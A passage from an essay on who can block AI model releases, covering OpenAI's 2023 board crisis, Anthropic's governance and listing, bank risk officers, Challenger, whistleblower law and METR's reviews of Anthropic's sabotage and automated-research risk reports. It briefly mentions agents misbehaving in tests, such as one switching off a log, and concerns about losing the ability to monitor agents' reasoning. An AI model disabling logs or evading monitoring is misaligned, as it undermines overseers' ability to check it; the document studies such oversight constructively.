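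Such a person has a drawback, which Rogoff also identified. After a large economic shock, the banker does too little to protect employment, so the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. For a developer, the equivalent of a shock is a time when withholding a model is itself dangerous. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw that only the new model can repair, and there is a 30% chance that the model is unsafe. If releasing it is worth −152 and withholding it −200, the company should release it. The cautious decider values the release at −272 and refuses, and someone who gave harm an infinite weight would never release anything.

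The person who can block a launch on safety grounds needs protection from being removed for doing so. If the chief executive can replace her the day she says no, the sales team will keep promising launch dates as if she couldn't block them, and her successor will know she was removed for refusing. A fixed term helps, as does a rule that only the board can remove her and must give its reasons. Removal should still be possible, because she might turn out to be incompetent, but it should take longer than the company can delay a launch, so that replacing her isn't a way to get that launch approved.

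### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had strong formal authority but almost no backing. A nonprofit controlled the company. The nonprofit's six directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Their statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. Microsoft found out only minutes before the public. Brockman resigned the same day.

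Staff and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused and appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. The crisis had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

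The evidence that money overturned a safety decision here is weak, although people often describe the episode that way. Shear wrote that week that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

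Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave fuller reasons in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, had sometimes lied to it, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded by citing WilmerHale's conclusions. If Toner is right, safety was indirectly part of the reason, because directors can't oversee precautions they have false information about.

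The board had less evidence than its decision required. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, that many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of its claims with the people concerned. The directors held no full inquiry and didn't give Altman a chance to answer, as WilmerHale noted. Their task was also harder because the charge was a pattern of small lies, which takes weeks to establish, rather than a single large lie that one document could prove.

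Employees didn't know what the directors knew, so they had to choose between a familiar leader and an accusation without details. Toner said the directors had kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. That explains their silence before Friday, but not why they still gave no example to support the accusation on Monday, when nearly the whole staff was in revolt. They may have feared a lawsuit.

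The structure was also at fault. OpenAI's board left nearly every decision to management and relied on its power to dismiss the chief executive. Aghion and Tirole describe a milder version of this arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. A subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop him later, but doing so is so disruptive that she intervenes only when the loss from letting him continue seems large. They compare it with impeaching a president. OpenAI's directors learned only after they had acted that the company could lose most of its staff. They had also never stopped a product in a way that employees would have seen as normal.

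A better explanation might have divided the employees, which would have made it harder for them to threaten to leave together. It probably wouldn't have been enough by itself, because Microsoft's offer and the share sale gave even persuaded employees good reasons to join the threat. A board in this position needs a smaller power that it exercises often enough for people to get used to it.

### Who can refuse a release now

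OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has since become an independent committee of the board, in September 2024. It can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with its concerns, without having to dismiss anyone.

The power gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. To satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, OpenAI agreed to keep the committee in the nonprofit and to let it demand safeguards, up to halting a release, even for a model that the company's own thresholds would allow. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints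 and can remove those directors. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The weak point is the overlap between the boards. When the new structure began, Altman and every other director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the corporation's board. Even then, most of the directors who could replace a stubborn committee would also sit on the board it might have to obstruct.

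Below the board, the chief executive or someone he chooses appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reject its advice. Such a group has real authority when the executives lack the time to form their own view. It loses that authority on the launches they care about most, because they will form their own view of those.

At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, so either can presumably block the other. In October 2024 the company made Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, the Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder is much harder to ignore or dismiss than a hired risk manager. But Kaplan helped build the business and owns a large stake in it, so he is hardly the unusually cautious outsider that Rogoff's argument calls for.

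The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, is a further check on these two. Its main power is to elect directors. It doesn't review ordinary releases, and its approval is necessary only in special cases, such as when the company invokes the clause on going ahead despite high industry-wide risk. If the trustees dislike a release, they can complain or gradually elect a different board, but changing the board would take far too long to affect a launch two weeks away.

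Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses internal councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires a plan when a model reaches an early-warning threshold. The plan goes for approval to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council (led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg), the Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework doesn't give anyone outside Google's management a veto over an individual model.

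| | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can veto | Who can remove the vetoer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic | Staff who draft the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Presumably either of them; the board; the trust in special cases | The board, most of whose members the trust generally elects |
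| Google DeepMind | Teams that test and build the model | One or more internal councils | The councils, and executives above them | Google's management |

The last column matters at least as much as the one before it. OpenAI has the clearest veto over a single release. Anthropic has the most independent body at the end of its chain of authority, but it is further from the release decision. At Google, a council that refused a release would depend on executives who are also responsible for the company's results.

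### After Anthropic's listing

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to sell shares on a stock exchange (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). According to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026), its registration documents gave 50.1% of the votes to Founder LLC, an entity made up of the seven co-founders, while the trust would still generally elect a majority of the board.

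The founders hold only about 10% of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Amazon holds close to 11% and Alphabet nearly 10%, and that together they own about two thirds of the non-voting shares. Voting power is therefore largely separate from ownership. Investors who want a model released can sell their shares or complain, but they can't outvote the founders or, in ordinary circumstances, choose most of the directors.

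This gives the founders strong backing for a delay they want, but it helps much less if they oppose the delay. The directors the trust elects would then have to insist on it against a chief executive whose group controls most shareholder votes. They could dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, but they might meet the same resistance from staff.

The trust can also lose its powers. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. If that rule survived the listing, the founders can now block any such change, because no supermajority is possible without their 50.1%. They can't make the change alone, but they would need far fewer allies than anyone else. The trust's independence therefore depends partly on the founders, whom it may have to restrain.

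### What banks learned about risk officers

Nobody has enough cases from AI companies to test which of these arrangements works, but banks offer better data. Bank traders can earn large bonuses by taking risks that lead to losses years later, and many banks employ a chief risk officer to restrain their risk-taking.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The 72 held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The two economists built an index of how strong each bank's risk management was, from six facts:

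- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank lost 4.7% on such a day. A rise of one standard deviation in the index went with tail risk that was 5.4% lower the following year in comparisons between banks, and 13.2% lower in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. So the average loss on a bad day would be about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. The difference is modest, but it may matter a good deal to a bank that borrows most of its money. Banks with a higher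 index before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits during it.

However, cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This looks more like a fixed culture than learning. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the part of its culture that never changes, and further tests suggested that shifting attitudes to risk couldn't explain the whole result. But Ellul and Yerramilli considered it very difficult to separate the effect of strong risk officers from that of a bank's culture.

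*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines reporting lines, which is closer to the question an AI company faces. It uses data on 372 American banks in 2006 and follows them from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than other banks, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Having a risk officer on the executive board, or having a risk committee, made no significant difference to share returns.

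The finding about reporting lines rests on very few banks. Aebi and his colleagues could trace the lines at only 85 banks. The officer reported to the board at seven and to the chief executive at six, so two or three unusual banks could have produced much of the difference. The study also could not reliably rule out that some other quality of those seven banks explained both their reporting line and their results.

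The same study also found that banks with a larger share of independent directors, or with more directors from finance, tended to do worse in the crisis, if there was any difference at all. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. Appointing independent directors may therefore not be enough, because a director can be independent of the chief executive and still want quick profits.

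The best causal evidence on whether board risk committees and chief risk officers reduce risk comes from the Dodd-Frank Act. Passed after the financial crisis, it required American banks above a certain size to appoint a board risk committee, and the largest ones to appoint a chief risk officer. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes a study by Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three other economists. They compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and with banks just below the size limit. Across 120 versions of the analysis, the new committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3%, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant change in the other 83%. Too few banks were near the larger size limit to compare those on either side of it, so the result for risk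 officers is less certain than the one for committees. At least one other analysis of the same law found that committees did reduce risk.

These findings are compatible, because a risk officer may help if the bank wants to restrain its traders and gives her high pay, a senior rank and access to the board, but a bank that only wants to satisfy the law can appoint someone with the same title and ignore her. JPMorgan had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost about $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, as *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (Bank Director, 2012) pointed out. An AI company should therefore expect little from a new safety officer alone. Giving the officer a direct line to the board is probably worthwhile, because it takes little to set up and means the board doesn't have to rely on a summary written by the head of product,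 but there is little evidence that it prevents losses.

### Four rules to write down

The tester's company still has to settle how its decision-makers will work, and it should do so before it has a particular model to argue about.

The first choice is between a single decider and a committee. A single decider can act quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame. Committee members may each rely on the others to study the issue. Aghion and Tirole show how this can happen when several superiors share the benefit of a good decision equally. If the superiors want different things, each has more reason to study the issue, but a subordinate may also play them off against one another.

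The voting rule matters as much as the number of people. Suppose three independent reviewers each object to 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If any one of them can stop a launch, the group stops 99% of unsafe models but also 27% of safe ones. If two must object, it stops 90% of unsafe models and only 3% of safe ones. With the earlier payoffs and a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, majority voting has an expected payoff of 33.8, compared with 27.5 for the individual veto. At a 20% chance, the veto does better, with 22.4 against 18.6 for majority voting. A company might therefore use majority votes for ordinary updates and individual vetoes for models near a dangerous threshold. However, if all three reviewers read the same one-page summary, their judgments are hardly independent, and the committee is little better than one reviewer.

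A superior can also put the burden of proof on the subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves the subordinate's proposals because Aghion and Tirole assume that his favourite project never harms her. In a footnote they drop this assumption and let one project do her real damage. Even if she knows nothing about the projects, she can then refuse to approve any of them until the subordinate gives her verifiable information that rules out the harmful one. This is the strongest use a busy board can make of its formal authority. The tester's chief executive can do the same without understanding agents, by refusing to sign until the head of product has shown her the logs of all 1,000 tasks and someone other than him has checked them.

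The company also needs a rule for ties, especially if two people share the decision. "Nothing changes until they agree" works well at a gate, because the model stays where it is. It works badly for withdrawing a model that customers already use, because the model keeps running while they argue. The rule should instead default to the action that is usually safer, which is to hold back an unreleased model or remove the disputed capability from a released one. It should also say who breaks the tie and by when, so that neither person can win by refusing to answer. The cautious action won't always be safer, as the example of the exploited flaw showed, so whoever breaks the tie must be able to depart from the default.

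Finally, someone will sometimes overrule the advice, and may be right to. That person should write the record herself before the launch, including the unedited recommendation, her reasons for rejecting it, and the evidence that would change her mind. A copy should go to whoever has the power to remove her. In the invented case, the chief executive would have to write to the board that the model had failed the company's own rule and that she was launching it anyway because she had promised the date, a reason she might find hard to put in writing.

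## Giving weight to dissent and independent evidence

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, joined a teleconference with NASA to recommend postponing the next morning's launch of Challenger because of the cold. They had good evidence of the danger and explained it to people who could have stopped the launch, but it went ahead.

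### The Challenger teleconference

Thiokol built each booster in segments, and two rubber rings sealed each joint. At ignition the joint opened slightly, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber springs back slowly. In a Thiokol bench test the year before, a ring at 75°F (24°C) lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F (10°C) still hadn't closed the gap after ten minutes. The coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), had let a lot of hot gas past the first ring. The engineers expected the rings to be about 20°F colder this time, and they advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

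NASA's managers disputed Thiokol's evidence that the cold was to blame, because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a seal expert at Thiokol, answered that the soot from the cold flight was much worse, but he couldn't quantify the difference. George Hardy of NASA said the recommendation appalled him, although he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

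Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued their case again until they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to launch, without asking the engineers to vote. They told NASA the data were inconclusive. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

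Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, although flight reviews normally required proof that it was safe. Their inconclusive data would have stopped the launch under the normal rule. The Rogers Commission (1986), the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' objection.

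The engineers could have made a stronger case from the flight record. Their argument that evening relied on flights with damaged rings, and the commission later added the undamaged ones. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had ring damage, as did all four colder flights. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results. But the engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and nobody on the call had the job of helping them make the best case for delay.

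### Vaughan's explanation, and Columbia

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) found that managers had followed NASA's rules, and she disputed the view that they had knowingly gambled with lives. Since 1981 the engineers and managers who worked on the booster joint had repeatedly found damage they hadn't expected, analysed it, and concluded that the O-rings still had a margin of safety. Each acceptance made the next one easier, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In one evening in January 1986, the engineers tried to overturn a judgement they had helped to support for years, in an organisation that trusted numbers over hunches.

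The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the main problem was pressure from a customer, NASA needed to protect the engineers and make sure their objection reached senior management. If Vaughan is right, that wouldn't have been enough, because most of the damage to people's judgement happened earlier, when nobody was objecting. NASA would also have needed limits that the people running the programme couldn't reinterpret, and people from outside it to review the accepted risks.

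The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's argument. A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, but managers had seen foam come loose so often that they treated it mainly as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. After Challenger, NASA had set up a safety office that reported to its head, but the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

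The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that shuttles were ready to launch, and be the only body that could grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. In the tester's company, such an authority would be responsible for the rule that the whole 95% interval must stay below 25 incidents per 1,000 tasks. Her 20 incidents give an interval that reaches about 31, so the head of product would have to ask the authority for an exception.

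NASA set up the authority in 2005 under its chief engineer. Within about two years it had spread the role among engineers at its centres, so the single strong body that the board wanted didn't last long. The dissent it made possible did carry some weight. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded their opposition to launching until NASA had redesigned part of the foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, publicly overruled them and gave his reasons. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight's success doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who had decided to take the risk and why.

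### Why a lone objector is a weak safeguard

The tester has to find the evidence, argue for the delay, and face any resentment it causes. A well-designed process would divide these jobs. Stopping a bad launch would mostly benefit customers and strangers, but she would bear most of the burden. She may also be wrong. If she both runs the tests and leads the argument against the launch, her colleagues have some reason to wonder whether she counted the borderline incidents fairly.

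In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why an organisation may do better with a separate advocate for each side than with one neutral investigator. They assume that the organisation can reward people only according to its final decision, because the effort and care behind an investigation are hard to measure.

Suppose a company plans a limited release. There is a 40% chance that a search would find evidence that the model is dangerous, and a separate 40% chance that another search would find evidence that its safeguards work. If the searches find only evidence of danger, the company should hold the model back. If they find only evidence that the safeguards work, it should release the model to everyone. If they find both or neither, it should stay with the limited release.

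A single investigator gets a bonus of 10 if her report changes the plan. Once she finds evidence of danger, she stops and collects the bonus, because if she also checked the safeguards, she would have a 40% chance of finding something that restores the original plan and loses her the bonus. The company then holds back 16% of its models when it should have given them a limited release. If she had started with the safeguards, it would have released 16% of its models too widely. Paying her when the plan stays the same doesn't help, because she could then earn the bonus by finding nothing.

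With two advocates, each gets 10 if the decision goes her way. Each has a 40% chance of finding evidence for her side, and her opponent has a 60% chance of finding none, so a search is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 to her. If a search costs less than that, both search, and the company can see both kinds of evidence. Each would hide evidence that helped the other side, but this does limited harm as long as her opponent can find it too.

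That condition fails easily in an AI company, because the product team usually controls the logs, the model and the staff who understand them. Suppose the team gives the danger advocate so little access that she finds existing evidence only half the time. Her search is now worth 1.2, so she won't search if it costs her 2. Even if she does, she will miss the danger in 20% of all models, and the executives will hear a confident case for release and a weak one against it. Such an adversarial process may be worse than none, because it looks fair. Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write an opposing case against a developer's safety case, and those experts would have the same problem without access to the developer's data.

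The other difficulty is pay, because companies reward people for launches through bonuses, promotions and the value of their shares, but seldom for a launch that didn't happen. Paying an advocate for every model she stops would tempt her to exaggerate. It is probably safer to have people outside the product line judge her on the quality of her cases, including those she loses.

### Ways to get an objection heard

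The simplest remedy is to guarantee dissent a place on the agenda. Before any release, someone would present the best case for delay, with time to prepare and the right to ask for data. Thiokol's engineers had a place on the agenda, which shows that it does little good if the meeting can treat inconclusive evidence as permission to launch. The presentation can also become a ritual. Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that people thought better in response to someone who really disagreed than to someone playing the part. A company should therefore give the time to a person who holds the objection, and appoint an advocate only if nobody does.

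A written objection can get further up a company than a spoken one, because a manager can't weaken it by summarising it. Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president for engineering in July 1985, warning that a failed joint could cost lives. The memo stayed inside the company and set no deadline for an answer. The tester's company could do better by sending every signed objection unedited to the board committee that can delay a release, and by requiring a written answer before the launch. If 40 people object to every model, directors will stop reading, so the company might ask objectors to say what they think will go wrong and what result would change their minds.

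A letter can also arrive too late to protect the people who wrote it. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, they wrote to the company's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been raising concerns for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed he was fired for doing so. OpenAI denied this and said there had been a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter mentioned.

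Korbak also said that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company gave this reason only verbally and without details, and talking to METR was his job. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, this is a bad way to dismiss someone who has recently objected to something. Other staff can't tell which conduct to avoid, so their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. A company can reduce this damage by having a director or an outside lawyer review any such dismissal before it takes effect, and by giving the employee written reasons.

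### Internal audit

A company can also ask a separate team to check whether objections and bad results reach the company's leadership. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed that AI companies adopt internal audit, a standard part of corporate governance, for this purpose. Internal auditors are employees but organisationally independent of senior management, and they report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

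Schuett places internal auditors in the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide up work on risk. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line gives the first expert help, monitors it and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. In the invented company, the product team is the first line and the tester is in the second. An auditor would check whether the head of product had pressed her to reclassify incidents and whether the one-page summary had kept her figures, but wouldn't repeat her 1,000 tasks. Schuett also suggests auditors as a contact point for whistleblowers.

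The studies that Schuett cites link internal audit with better fraud prevention, stronger controls and better financial results. As with risk officers in banks, this may be because careful companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice. The last limit may matter most in AI, because few people can tell whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, and most of those who can already work for the teams that an auditor would examine. An accountant, by contrast, can learn fairly quickly whether somebody approved an invoice.

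### Anonymous reports

Anonymity lets people report a problem without risking their careers, and it is most useful for facts that somebody else can verify. A claim like "The model switched off a log in task 614" is easier to check than "Testing felt rushed", and nobody can ask the writer what she meant unless the system lets them exchange messages. In a small team, the facts may also reveal who wrote the report. If only the tester has read the 20 transcripts, colleagues will know who wrote an anonymous note about the transcripts.

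Who receives the reports matters too. Since 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about the officer to the board. At OpenAI in 2023, part of the directors' case against Altman depended on what staff would say about him. *The Washington Post* reported that the later investigation gave employees no confidential way to share information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Without confidentiality, an inquiry will hear mainly from people who have little to lose by speaking.

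### OpenAI's exit agreements and the departures of 2024

Employees who fail to persuade a company can leave and say why. But in May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. For many, the shares were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly when it built human-level AI, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

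Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed the clauses that month and released former employees from them. He later wrote that he wanted staff to be able to raise concerns and be comfortable doing so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

By then, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer. They included Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling future AI systems and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Not all eight left in protest, and OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them over alleged leaks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes further losses, including two changes of leader on the catastrophic risk team in less than a year that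 OpenAI did not announce. A resignation can warn the public, but it also removes a senior person who could have objected to the next launch.

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought she would be more effective outside it, and founded the organisation that became METR, a lasting source of external evidence. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she had been among the most openly critical employees and was "not very good at navigating political things". A company that relies on lone advocates will lose people like her, or hear only from those with better political skills.

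### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

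Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and every quarter it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. She must still be able to afford a long dispute with a very rich employer.

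The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it would cover the tester but not an ordinary engineer who noticed the same transcripts. A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Twenty mostly trivial actions by an agent don't come near that. The tester's best argument might be that the company had broken the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. Launching anyway would probably be a violation she could report if that framework contains the rule her model failed, but not if the rule is only in an internal document.

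The act also does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. Korbak's conversations with METR, for example, would not clearly be protected, whatever he said in them. Other California laws protect whistleblowers more generally, but mainly when they report that their employer is breaking the law.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

An outsider can also examine the company's evidence, which doesn't require anyone to have the courage to dissent. Anthropic tried this in 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal critique and a review by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, which let the reviewers see what would be withheld from the public.

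A more revealing test followed in 2026. Anthropic's February risk report had rated the danger from automated research "very low", mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the automated tests had become too easy to settle this, so Anthropic relied chiefly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the rating. Its main criticisms were these:

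- The lowest answer to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every employee had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced the same reassuring result.
- The survey was introduced to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the others.
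- Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. In fact one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation didn't rule out the danger.

This is the same one-sided rechecking that could lower the tester's count. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

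METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from this model was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had therefore reached a reasonable conclusion by a weak argument, one that might fail for a stronger model. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It also wanted Anthropic to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on research.

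Anthropic's first response was modest. Expecting Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey, METR published a second version of its review that dropped its complaint about how the company had presented the evidence but kept its complaints about the reasoning. In August Anthropic published its next report, which rated the danger from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this rating as noticeably less confident than before. Anthropic's report also raised the rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research that autumn. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review but had not done so when the report appeared, as Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)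 points out.

The February exercise had two weaknesses as a check on decisions. First, METR published its review on 8 May, ten weeks after the report, and the review didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic already had. The review could improve the next report but couldn't affect the release of the model it covered. Second, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and a veto would have been noticeable because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. But even if a company never refuses permission to publish, needing it gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism.

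### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator might solve both problems, because she can see evidence before a decision and look for it herself. Amodei promised in September 2026 that such evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

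Companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who learns how one laboratory trains its models could take the method to a rival. The details that make a model valuable may also be the ones that show it is dangerous. The measures under discussion included forbidding an evaluator to work at two laboratories at once and having employees watch evaluators at work, which protects secrets but may stop staff from talking freely.

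On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

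Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can choose its inspectors and ask them to leave. METR's strongest protection is probably its reputation, since ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic.

The company's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Its first task is the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, and Anthropic may widen its rights afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, will work on model tests and simulated attacks. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI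 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, but Accenture has such business with Anthropic. Faculty's staff may still find faults, but readers have less reason to trust a clean report from them.

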